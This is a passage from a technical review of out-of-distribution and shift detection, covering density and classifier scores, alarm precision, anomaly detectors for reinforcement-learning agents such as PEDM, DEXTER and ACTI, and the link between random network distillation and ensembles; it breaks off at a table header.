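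A plain grey image, with every pixel value equal to 0, has the highest density, yet the training distribution would almost never produce anything like it. Images at the usual distance from grey each have a lower density, but there are vastly more possible images at that distance than close to grey, so almost all training images lie there.

One remedy is to flag an image if its density is unusually high or unusually low, which would catch the low-contrast images. But this would miss most images in which half the numbers have a variance of 1.75 and the other half 0.25, because their squares again add up to about 3,072. More generally, Jaziri and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any single score there are other distributions whose images get exactly the same spread of scores as the training images.

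Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also object that, by Bayes' rule, the chance that an image is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ is only the denominator. In their example, the training data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, the OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The true training density ranks numbers by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the training data far to the left gets a higher AUROC, 0.921, because its error happens to be in the direction away from the OOD data, so it ranks larger numbers as more novel.

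Density is therefore useful as a novelty score only when compared with something else. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes one such comparison, likelihood regret, which fine-tunes the generative model on the test image and compares the image's likelihood before and after. The pseudo-counts used in exploration also depend on how the density changes after one more observation of the same state, so the failure of raw density doesn't necessarily apply to them.

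### The case against classifier scores

Li and colleagues argue that classifier scores have a similar flaw. Softmax and energy scores measure how sure the classifier is about the label, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the image's features are, but none of them measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. An OOD image can get a confident label and have ordinary features, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart.

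To demonstrate this, they trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 0.537.

Label uncertainty can also make ordinary images look OOD. Many ImageNet photographs, like the plate of pizza and salad, show several objects, so more than one label fits. Logit-based scores separated these ordinary images from a set of OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, such scores missed more than 60% of OOD images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ones.

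*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) supports part of this argument theoretically. If all the training images come from one domain, such as X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to identify the disease. The paper proves that a classifier that keeps only the information useful for its labels will discard that fact, so it may fail to notice an image that isn't an X-ray. Real networks don't discard everything they don't need, and the paper treats partial loss separately.

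Li and colleagues also examined several proposed repairs:

- **More training data.** A Bayesian classifier becomes surer of its parameters as it sees more ordinary data, so its epistemic uncertainty falls even though OOD images still exist. In a small experiment, detection became worse as the training set grew.
- **Practice with outliers.** Training a network to be unsure about a set of OOD images improved detection on most of the new-class tests. It also reduced the network's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.
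- **An extra class for everything else.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then rejected bottles and cans successfully, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Larger models.** The features of a very large model trained on internet-scale data still did not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult near-OOD collection.

### Replies and further evidence

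Some failures that look fundamental can be repaired. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point to Mahalanobis distance, which was sound in principle but applied to unsuitable raw features. This doesn't resolve the cats and dogs example, since rescaling features can't restore a difference that the network never learned.

Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a scanned-document detector with an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. Memos were supposed to be the new class, but the training data included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. With the tests corrected, however, the results supported Li and colleagues. A classifier with access to labelled OOD examples could separate them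 from in-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

That comparison sets a very high standard. Li and colleagues also use an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on examples from the same OOD collection it is tested on. Lee and Kang measured how much of the advantage of such training remains when the test images come from a collection the detector has not seen.

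| What the detector learned from OOD examples | ImageNet, same / new collection | CIFAR-100, same / new collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 / 0.891 | 0.808 / 0.808 |
| How to weight 13 summaries of the distances to classes | 0.921 / 0.902 | 0.852 / 0.804 |
| How to weight all the features | 0.989 / 0.917 | 0.945 / 0.747 |

For CIFAR-100, weighting all the features greatly improved detection on the collection that supplied the OOD examples, but on a new collection it did worse than using no OOD examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognise a particular collection, so the gap between an ordinary detector and an oracle exaggerates what a better general-purpose detector could gain. The result also confirms Li and colleagues' claim that the features which reveal one kind of OOD image often fail to reveal another.

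A more basic reply is that any detector built in advance has to use a substitute for the ideal ratio, and a substitute can still rank images well. Label confidence and feature distance often do, as their high scores on far-OOD collections show. The criticism is strongest for near-OOD images, where the classifier may have had no reason to learn what distinguishes them from in-distribution images.

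Users may also care more about wrong answers than about where an image came from. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on images that many people had labelled. They ranked the methods by how well each identified inputs where the classifier did worse than the best possible predictor, and this ranking differed greatly from the one for OOD detection. So a score that detects OOD inputs poorly can still help users decide when to trust a classifier. Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide first whether a system should handle a shift or report it.

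### How many alarms are correct

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common OOD images are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose one in 1,000 images sent to the food app is new, and the detector flags 95% of the new images and 5% of the ordinary ones. Out of a million images, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
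| Ordinary | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are correct, or about 1.9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is new, the detector catches a share $t$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the rest, the proportion of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

An alarm still raises the chance that an image is new from 0.1% to 1.9%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 19,000. Having 53 false alarms for each correct one may be tolerable if the app only asks the user to take another photograph, but probably not if a human has to review every alarm. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could flag only about one in 1,050 ordinary images.

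This problem is easy to miss in test collections because such a large share of their images are OOD. OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test has 45,000 ordinary images, and NINCO has 5,879 OOD images. On that mixture, a detector with the same 95% and 5% rates as the one in the food app would be correct in about 71% of its alarms.

The detection rate in this example is also optimistic. The logit-based scores that Li and colleagues tested detected fewer than 40% of OOD images on average while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. If one image in 1,000 were OOD, fewer than 0.8% of the flags would be correct.

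Engineers seldom know in advance what share of inputs will be new, and that share may change after deployment. *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu) proposes a decision rule that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, as inputs arrive one at a time. Such a rule can make alarms more trustworthy by raising fewer of them, but it can't improve the underlying score. If new and ordinary images get similar scores, the detector must miss most of the new ones to keep false alarms rare.

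## Detecting shift in a deployed reinforcement learning agent

Engineers can test an image classifier's detector one image at a time, but an agent's actions affect what it observes next. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium et al., 2022) describes an agent that drives over a shelf because the shelf has moved. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, so one small change leads to several unfamiliar situations.

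The agent's run is also a sequence, so a fault too slight to detect in one step may be obvious after fifty. But a good policy can hide a fault by correcting for it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) disturbed Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, by changing its physics or the policy's actions by up to 100%. The policy compensated so well that it lost only 2% of its reward. Because the pole and cart stayed in familiar positions, six detectors that used only states had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.55.

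### Uncertainty about the value of an action

Early work took the novelty score from the agent's own network. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) used a Q-learning agent, whose network estimates the future reward of each action, and took the network's epistemic uncertainty about that estimate as the score. The agent learned to cross a 12-by-4 grid from a start in the left half to a target in the right half. The test swapped the two halves, so the agent started on the right, in situations it had never encountered.

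The uncertainty score has two versions. In the bootstrap version, ten output layers each learn from a different random part of the data, and the score is the spread of their estimates. In the dropout version, the program makes the estimate ten times, switching off a few random neurons each time, and the score is again the spread. The bootstrap score was higher in the mirrored grid than in the ordinary one at every stage of training. The dropout score was sometimes higher in the ordinary grid as training went on, so whether the alarm worked would have depended on when training stopped.

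Robotics researchers still use disagreement among value networks to detect shift. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model to propose its next skill. The model sometimes proposes an impossible one, such as picking up the table, and the robot may select it because its value network gives it a high value. Several value networks disagree about ten times as much on impossible proposals as on ordinary ones, so a simple threshold can catch them. The engineers used known impossible proposals to help set the thresholds, but they would not have such examples for an unforeseen fault.

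A value network scores a state and an action before the agent sees the action's result, so it would not detect the locked gate in the warehouse, which shows up only in that result.

### Prediction error

Haider and colleagues' detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), predicts the result and checks it. Five networks learn from ordinary runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each outputs a normal distribution, because the same action doesn't always have exactly the same effect. The program draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and the novelty score is the error of the best one,

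$$h_t = \min_{i}\ \frac{1}{d}\left\lVert \hat s^{(i)}_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of variables in the state. Suppose the warehouse robot usually moves between 0.9 and 1.1 metres when it drives on, and the 1,000 guesses cover that range. If it moves 1.08 metres, some guess will be almost exactly right and the score will be close to zero. If worn tyres let it slide to 1.5 metres and the nearest guess is 1.2, the score is 0.3², or 0.09.

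Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated machines. They changed the body's mass, pushed on one part of it, or altered the policy's actions before those actions took effect. Minor changes were about 1% and severe ones up to 100%.

| AUROC | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, severe changes | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Prediction error, minor changes | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
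| Spread of predictions, severe changes | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

PEDM detected the severe change in Cartpole that the state-only detectors missed, because it used the policy's chosen action to predict what should follow. It missed the minor changes, but these reduced the policy's reward by at most about 1%. Haider and colleagues regard such misses as acceptable.

The last row of the table is for a score that uses only the spread of the 1,000 predictions and ignores the actual result. Haider and colleagues suggest that the five networks often make the same confident mistake. This makes sense because all five were trained in the same unaltered world, so their predictions for a familiar action should still agree after its effect has changed.

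Choosing a threshold proved harder than ranking. Haider and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score in five held-out ordinary runs. A HalfCheetah run has 1,000 steps, compared with 150 or 200 for the other machines, so its five runs were more likely to contain an unusually high score, and its threshold ended up too high. On a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, this threshold scored 0.60, while one set at the average ordinary score achieved 0.83. On the other three machines, the highest score was the better choice.

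### Adding up weak evidence

PEDM judges each step separately. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that this misses faults such as a smudged lens, where each reading is only slightly wrong but the errors are related across steps. Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten readings of each variable and computes hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. The forest is a collection of random decision trees that keep splitting the training data until each example stands alone. Unusual examples take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher scores.

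A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up the scores over time with the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. If $A_t$ is the novelty score at step $t$ and $\bar A$ is its average in ordinary runs, the running total is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A - k\right),$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes a threshold. The slack $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. Scores above $\bar A + k$ raise the total and lower scores reduce it, but never below zero, so a long quiet period can't delay a later alarm.

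Suppose the average is 0.40, the slack is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.60. A fault begins at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, $A_t$ | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Total, $S_t$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The alarm sounds at step 9, although no single score was above 0.65. If ordinary scores occasionally reach 0.70, a detector that checks each step separately needs a threshold above 0.70 to avoid false alarms, so it would miss this fault. In CUSUM, one score of 0.70 adds only 0.25 to the total.

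DEXTER+C sets the slack to zero. Even ordinary variation then eventually pushes the total past any threshold, so the threshold has to be chosen for a particular run length. Nasvytis and colleagues choose it so that about 1% of ordinary runs set off the alarm. However, their printed calibration step omits the reset to zero. The total is never higher without resets than with them, so following the printed steps could set the threshold too low and cause more false alarms than intended.

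The simplest test isolates correlated noise. The detector watches one sensor while the true state stays constant. At first the errors in the readings are independent. Then each error starts to depend on the previous one, or on the one before that, while the size of the noise stays the same. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 when errors depended on the previous one and 0.83 when they depended on the one before that. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50, no better than chance. Its networks had learned that the errors were unpredictable, and correlated errors of the same size are no further from its predictions. Keeping a running total of PEDM's scores didn't help, because the individual scores carried no information about the change. DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER with a running total, took 20 to 28 steps to raise the alarm, while PEDM never raised it within the 200-step run.

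On the changes to physics and actions that Haider and colleagues had introduced, PEDM had the higher AUROC in nine of ten tests with severe changes, and DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of ten with minor ones. PEDM with a running total detected every severe change in Cartpole within three steps, while DEXTER+C took at least 50, partly because its statistics need a window of readings. The value of DEXTER's success with minor changes depends on the alarm's purpose. Haider and colleagues wouldn't want an alarm for a change that leaves the policy's performance intact, but an engineer who wants to find a failing part before it breaks probably would.

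### Two statistics instead of hundreds

DEXTER is slow because it computes 794 statistics for every variable. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but used only two. For a window of readings $x_1, \dots, x_w$, these are the mean and

$$k = s\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right),$$

which measures how close the latest reading is to the earlier ones. The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ set the scale. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER.

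Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why such simple statistics can detect correlated noise. The mean alone may account for much of it. The average of ten independent errors has a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of a single error, because the highs and lows mostly cancel. If each error keeps 95% of the previous one and the overall size of the noise is unchanged, neighbouring errors are nearly equal and little cancels, so the ratio rises to about 0.92. Window averages that were rare before the change become common, and the detector can respond to this without measuring any correlation.

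When correlated noise of medium strength disturbed the state of Reacher, a simulated arm, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.51 for DEXTER and 0.55 for PEDM. DEEDEE scored higher than PEDM in 11 of the 12 tests with noisy observations, not all 12 as the paper's text states. In the exception, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. On severe changes to Reacher's physics and actions, PEDM scored at least 0.95 in four of five tests, while DEEDEE never scored above 0.72. DEEDEE, which needs little compute, is therefore a better replacement for DEXTER than for PEDM.

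### A comparison within a world model

PEDM predicts a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. For agents that see images, Zollicoffer and colleagues use DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. At each step, the model forms a belief about the present situation from its memory of the run so far and the current image. Call this full belief $q$. The detector compares it with three others: $p_{\text{mem}}$, based on memory alone, $p_{\text{img}}$, based on the image alone, and $p_0$, based on neither. It raises no alarm as long as

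$$D(q \,\|\, p_{\text{mem}}) \le D(q \,\|\, p_0) - D(q \,\|\, p_{\text{img}}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

In a familiar world, memory predicts the present well, so the left side is small. Suppose it is 1 and the right side is 9 − 3 = 6. When lava appears on the floor, memory no longer predicts what the agent sees, and the left side rises to 7. The model also has trouble interpreting the image by itself, so the right side falls to 9 − 5 = 4. The detector raises an alarm because 7 exceeds 4.

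This rule is attractive because nobody has to choose a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that choosing one requires some idea of how large the changes will be, which conflicts with the aim of detecting changes that no one foresaw. But engineers can also set a threshold from ordinary runs alone, as DEXTER+C does, by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. With a fixed rule, they can't make that choice. The rule also relies on a well-trained model, and early in training it flagged everything as new.

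### Comparing each step with a clean twin

Most of these tests introduce a fault partway through a run and check whether scores are higher after it than before. This is misleading if scores rise during a run anyway. For example, a detector that outputs only the step number is useless, but if the fault begins at step 166, every later score is higher than every earlier one, and the AUROC is a perfect 1.

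OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, removes this error by pairing each faulty run with a clean twin, a second run that has the same random seed but no fault. Mittag and colleagues compare the two runs' scores at each step after the fault. The step-counting detector gives both runs the same score at any given step, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

They tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. One detector estimated how quickly similar runs drift apart, a quantity physicists use to study chaos. Averaged over nine kinds of fault, its AUROC was 0.90 when they compared scores within the same run, but only 0.54 against the twin's scores. On runs without any fault, its AUROC was still 0.81 when they labelled the later steps as anomalous. PEDM's scores depended less on how late in the run a step came. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 within the same run to 0.87 against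 the twin, the highest of the eight in that comparison.

Changes in the score during a run can also make a detector look worse than it is. In Haider and colleagues' tests of minor changes, some state-only detectors had AUROCs as low as 0.23. In Cartpole and Pusher, the machine first moves into a stable position and then stays there. This opening movement makes up a small part of the training data, so these detectors gave it higher scores than the later, disturbed steps.

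In the twin, some faults were harder to detect than others. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.999 for random sensor noise, 0.70 for delayed observations, and 0.64 for a change in the effect of the main engine alone. A detector that ranks steps well may still raise its alarm too late. With its threshold again set to the highest score from ordinary runs, PEDM had an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.84, but an average delay of only 49 steps.

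### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In a later study, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on ten policies in each of six environments. They fixed the severity of every fault before running any detector, so they could not choose levels that favored their own. They also repeated the check on fault-free runs, where eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and their own new method, falsely reported an anomaly when the comparison was within a run.

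That method, ACTI, uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and the other predicts the current state from the next one. ACTI takes the difference between their prediction errors. The researchers hoped that ordinary transitions that are hard to predict would be hard in both directions, so that the difficulty would cancel out. ACTI measures how far this difference is from its usual value at the same step of an ordinary run, then averages the result over the last 20 steps.

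ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, ahead of PEDM at 0.917 and DEXTER at 0.905. The lead was largest for the weakest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. But a control version without the backward model did just as well.

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 |
| Include the action | +0.010 |
| Compare with the usual value at the same step, instead of one overall value | +0.009 |
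| Add the backward model | −0.002, not statistically significant |

The version without the backward model also raised its alarm about two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend it over their original design. Averaging may also explain much of the lead over PEDM, because PEDM scores single steps. That lead was 0.041, about the same as the gain from averaging, although the researchers measured that gain only for faults of medium severity.

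The twin run also corrected their estimate of how much including the action helps. In a pilot with one policy and comparisons within a run, the benefit had appeared to be 0.09, nine times the final figure.

An AUROC of 0.958 still leaves many false alarms. The researchers set most thresholds so that the detector flagged about 5% of ordinary steps, or about 25 false alarms in a 500-step run without a fault. This false-alarm rate also makes short delays less impressive. ACTI took 11 steps on average to detect a fault, but a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would take only about 20.

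Comparing each step with the same step of earlier runs may be hard to apply to a robot that works all day. Every landing starts high above the ground, so the agent is in a similar situation at step 300 of each run. A warehouse robot could be anywhere in the building at step 300, so its engineers would need another way to match situations, such as by place and task.

### Tests that hardly need an agent

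Müller and colleagues argued in 2022 that most tests of anomaly detection for agents were really ordinary pattern-recognition problems. Researchers added noise to observations, inserted frames from another game or turned the picture upside down. A standard image model could probably detect such changes without any information about actions or their results. Müller and colleagues wanted tests with anomalies that arise in the agent's environment, such as road workers who appear only occasionally or conditions that keep changing.

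Later work has only partly met this demand. DEXTER's test with correlated noise requires a detector that processes sequences, but it involves no decisions, since nothing the agent does affects the sensor. The 0.958 for ACTI is an average over the four faults that the researchers could reproduce reliably in all six environments. For three of these, they altered the recording after the run, so the policy never reacted to the false readings. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, affected what the agent did next. Changes to the dynamics passed the checks in only some environments and don't count towards the average.

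Simple faults are still worth detecting because real sensors do become noisy and fail, and it is even better if an ordinary signal monitor can catch them. But catching these faults is weak evidence that a detector would notice a moved shelf.

### When training hides the change

Engineers usually want a policy that ignores irrelevant changes. One way to get it is to vary the lighting, colours or friction in the simulator, so that the policy learns to work in all of these conditions. Müller and colleagues see a conflict between this goal and detecting shift. In their example, a car that has learned to ignore the scenery because it doesn't matter for driving may also ignore the first signs of a forest fire. The danger is greater if the engineers have specified the task badly, since the agent then learns to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the wrong objective.

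How serious the conflict is depends on where the detector gets its information. A score computed from the policy's own network can't use details that the network has discarded. PEDM avoids this by learning a separate model from the full state. A policy that generalises well therefore doesn't necessarily prevent detection. In the Cartpole test, the disturbance barely affected the policy, yet PEDM detected it with an AUROC of 0.96.

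Varied training also widens the reference data, even for a separate detector, so a change such as stronger gravity may no longer count as unusual, and someone has to decide whether it should. Müller and colleagues suggest that the policy should act sensibly in new conditions while the detector still reports them. They also suggest that engineers use their knowledge of the task to list the changes that don't matter. They leave open whether methods that improve generalisation make detection worse in practice.

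Under this arrangement, the better the policy copes with change, the more of the alarms concern harmless changes. Müller and colleagues warn that operators who receive too many alarms stop paying attention to them.

### What can follow an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the agent can do something better than continue. It might stop, switch to a more cautious policy, ask a person for help or learn from the new conditions. Stopping may be impossible, as it is for a lander in mid-air. The other responses can fail because of the same fault that set off the alarm. A backup controller has to use the same jammed engine, and a remote operator may be looking through the same smudged lens. Engineers therefore need to test both the alarm and the response under the fault.

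The detector studies in this section give little guidance on how to respond to a detected shift. Haider and colleagues state that their method needs a suitable fallback but don't provide one. Zollicoffer and colleagues recorded the steps at which their detector would have stopped the agent, but didn't retrain the agent. In their later study, Mittag and colleagues named stopping, deferring and switching to a backup controller as possible responses, but tested none of them.

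Detection is easier for the robot that queries a language model for its next skill, because its detector examines each proposed skill before the robot acts on it. The robot can then reject the proposal and consider another. A detector that waits for the result of an action would find the problem only after the robot had hit the gate.

To decide when to ask for help, a robot also needs to estimate its chance of failure. Suppose a call to an operator takes one minute of work, a failed delivery wastes 20 minutes, and the operator can always prevent the failure. The robot should then call when the chance of failure is above 5%. A novelty score doesn't measure that chance. In Cartpole, PEDM reliably detected changes that reduced the policy's reward by only 2%, so an operator who answered every such alarm would mostly have found the policy working well.

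Danesh and colleagues study this decision in their work on coordinating with experts. To estimate the chance of failure from a novelty score, engineers would need records of what happened when the agent carried on after an alarm. A robot that always stops after an alarm never produces such records, so engineers would have to collect them in simulation or under close supervision.

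## Whether exploration scores work as test-time detectors

An agent trained with an exploration bonus has a working novelty score when training ends. Engineers could freeze that score and use it to detect unfamiliar inputs at test time, instead of collecting new runs and fitting a detector to them.

1. Exploration and shift detection both need a measure of how little data a system has about a situation.
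2. Exploration scores estimate this lack of data.
3. A frozen exploration score will therefore be high after a shift and low otherwise.

### Gaps in the argument

A test-time alarm has to detect more than a lack of data. If someone locks the warehouse gate after training, the robot has plenty of data on driving out of the main aisle, but the data are out of date. Collecting more before the gate was locked would only have made the robot more confident in the wrong outcome. The robot may also lack data where it needs no warning, such as in a new annex that works just like the main aisle. Neither case matters much during training, because the robot keeps updating its data and a needless trip to the annex does little harm.

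Exploration scores also estimate the lack of data only roughly. The pseudo-counts in *Freeway* were far below the real counts. Random network distillation (RND) scores a state by one network's error in copying another's output, and it can give very different bonuses to equally familiar states. An exploring agent can do well despite such errors, but a test-time detector using these scores would repeat them each time the state was visited.

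The conclusion also assumes that the score's reference data match what the policy has learned. A score left over from exploration may be low in places where the finished policy does badly, as with the robot's early visits to the packing area. RND's copying network can also forget old data, but it may not forget the same places as the policy.

These problems arise when engineers reuse the trained score with its weights from the end of exploration. They could instead reuse only the method and train a new RND network on data they choose for the alarm. Most of the evidence is about this second approach.

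### What RND measures in very wide networks

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for the claim that exploration scores estimate a lack of data. It compares RND with a deep ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. The ensemble's uncertainty is the variance of the networks' outputs, much as in the disagreement bonus.

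The proof relies on a simplification that holds for infinitely wide networks. Training on one input also changes the output at other inputs, and in this limit a fixed function $\Theta(x,x')$, the neural tangent kernel, determines by how much. A case with a single training input $x_1$ shows why the two methods agree. Let $r = \Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$, which is 1 if training on $x_1$ changes the output at $x$ just as much as the output at $x_1$, and 0 if it leaves the output at $x$ alone. A network that starts as the random function $f_0$ and learns the label $y_1$ ends up with the output

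$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + r\,\bigl(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\bigr).$$

Random starting functions average zero, so the ensemble's average output is $r y_1$, and each network differs from it by $f_0(x) - r f_0(x_1)$. In RND, let $\epsilon_0$ be the difference between the copying network and its target before training. Training removes the error at $x_1$ and leaves

$$\epsilon_\infty(x) = \epsilon_0(x) - r\,\epsilon_0(x_1)$$

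at $x$. The two expressions have the same form. Since $\epsilon_0$ is the difference between two independent random networks, its variance is twice that of $f_0$, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_\infty(x)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}\left[f_\infty(x)\right].$$

Suppose the untrained outputs at $x$ and $x_1$ have variance 1 and correlation $r$. The ensemble variance is then $1 - r^2$, which is 0.19 for an input with $r = 0.9$ and 1 for an unrelated input. RND's expected squared error is twice as large in both cases, which leaves the ranking unchanged. (The paper's first statement of the result omits the factor of two, but its proof and a later theorem include it.)

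Zanger and colleagues prove the result for any number of training inputs. They also show that half the average squared error of an RND network with $K$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ separate networks. The sample variance of five networks has a standard deviation of about 71% of the true variance. With 500 RND outputs, the standard deviation falls to about 6%, so one pair of networks can replace an ensemble of 501.

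The label $y_1$ does not appear in the variance. In this limit, both scores depend on which inputs the networks were trained on, but not on the correct answers for those inputs. This seriously limits their use as an alarm. Locking the gate after training does not make the networks disagree, which fits the poor results that Haider and colleagues got from the spread of their models' predictions.

### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

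A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and narrows it as data arrive. Ordinary wide ensembles do not quite do this, because the covariance between their untrained outputs differs from the kernel $\Theta$ that governs training. Zanger and colleagues remove the mismatch by changing RND's target to

$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla u_0(x)^\top \psi^*.$$

Here $\nabla u_0(x)$ lists how much each weight of the untrained copying network $u_0$ affects its output at $x$, and $\psi^*$ is a list of random numbers with zeros for the last layer's weights. The last layer's part of $\Theta$ already equals the covariance of the network's own random start. The new target supplies the rest, so the initial errors have exactly the covariance $\Theta$. After training on the inputs $X$, the variance of the error is

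$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the part that the training inputs remove. The result is the posterior variance of a Bayesian model whose prior covariance is $\Theta$. Each output's error is also a random draw from that model's posterior, shifted to have mean zero.

### What finite networks may lose

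The proofs assume infinitely wide, fully connected networks with a particular scaling of the weights. They also assume that training minimizes squared error on a fixed dataset, in infinitely small steps, until the error on that dataset is zero. The match with ensembles also requires the copying network, the target and the ensemble members to share one architecture.

Real networks learn features as they train, so the effect that training on one input has on the prediction for another changes. Zanger and colleagues leave open how much of the equivalence still holds in that case. One possible difference is that an ensemble learns features that help with its task, while RND's copying network learns features that help it imitate random outputs. If the lamps in the warehouse changed colour, the members of an ensemble that had learned to ignore colour might still agree, while RND might give a high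 score.

Their numerical check used small networks and artificial data with three numbers per input. It compared the modified RND with an ensemble built to match the Bayesian model, and the two agreed more closely as the networks became wider. It did not test standard RND or measure how well either method detects shift.

Even if RND's scores exactly matched those of the corresponding ensemble, RND would detect out-of-distribution inputs only as well as that ensemble does. The equivalence also depends on both methods learning from the same inputs, so it doesn't show whether the data an agent collects while exploring are the right reference for its finished policy.

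### One method in both roles

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology (Zanger, 2026), tests one method on both shift detection and exploration. The method, presented earlier in *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025), trains a single network to estimate the variance of an infinite ensemble without building one. The network learns to predict how strongly the training data affect the output for a given input, and subtracting this from $\Theta(x,x)$ gives the variance.

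The detection test used four collections of small images: handwritten digits, Japanese characters, letters in various typefaces, and clothes. Each model learned from one collection, then scored images from the others and altered images from its own. The table shows average AUROCs over ten repetitions.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.857 |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 0.940 |
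| RND | 0.944 |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 0.966 |
| The same, with altered copies of the training images | 0.982 |
| The same, with unlabelled images from the test collections | 0.986 |

The last version had an advantage that engineers would lack against an unforeseen shift. RND did about as well as 15 networks, which is consistent with the equivalence result. But clothes look very different from digits, so the test is weak evidence about subtle shifts.

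In the exploration test, agents searched for a goal in a *Doom* maze from three starting distances. Only the new method found the goal in all ten runs at every distance, and RND came closest to matching this result. The new method was therefore better than RND both as a detector and as an exploration bonus. This is weak evidence of a general link between detection and exploration performance, since only these two methods were used in both tests.

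The two tests also used separate models. One learned from a fixed set of images, and the other learned from the changing stream of data that an exploring agent produces. Zanger notes that the theory assumes a fixed dataset and that the effect of a changing stream is an open problem. The thesis does not test a frozen exploration bonus, which would have learned from such a stream, as a detector.

### RND as a failure alarm for robots

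Robotics researchers have started using RND to predict when a robot will fail. Römer and colleagues trained a new RND network for each finished policy, using 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot. Their score therefore did not come from an exploring agent. The RND network takes features from the policy's image encoder instead of raw images, so it responds mainly to changes that can affect the policy's actions. Its copying network has six layers and its target has four, so it does not meet the conditions of the equivalence proof.

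The researchers tested RND and a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its actions, each on its own, and an alarm that went off only when both scores were high. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | RND | Action uncertainty | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
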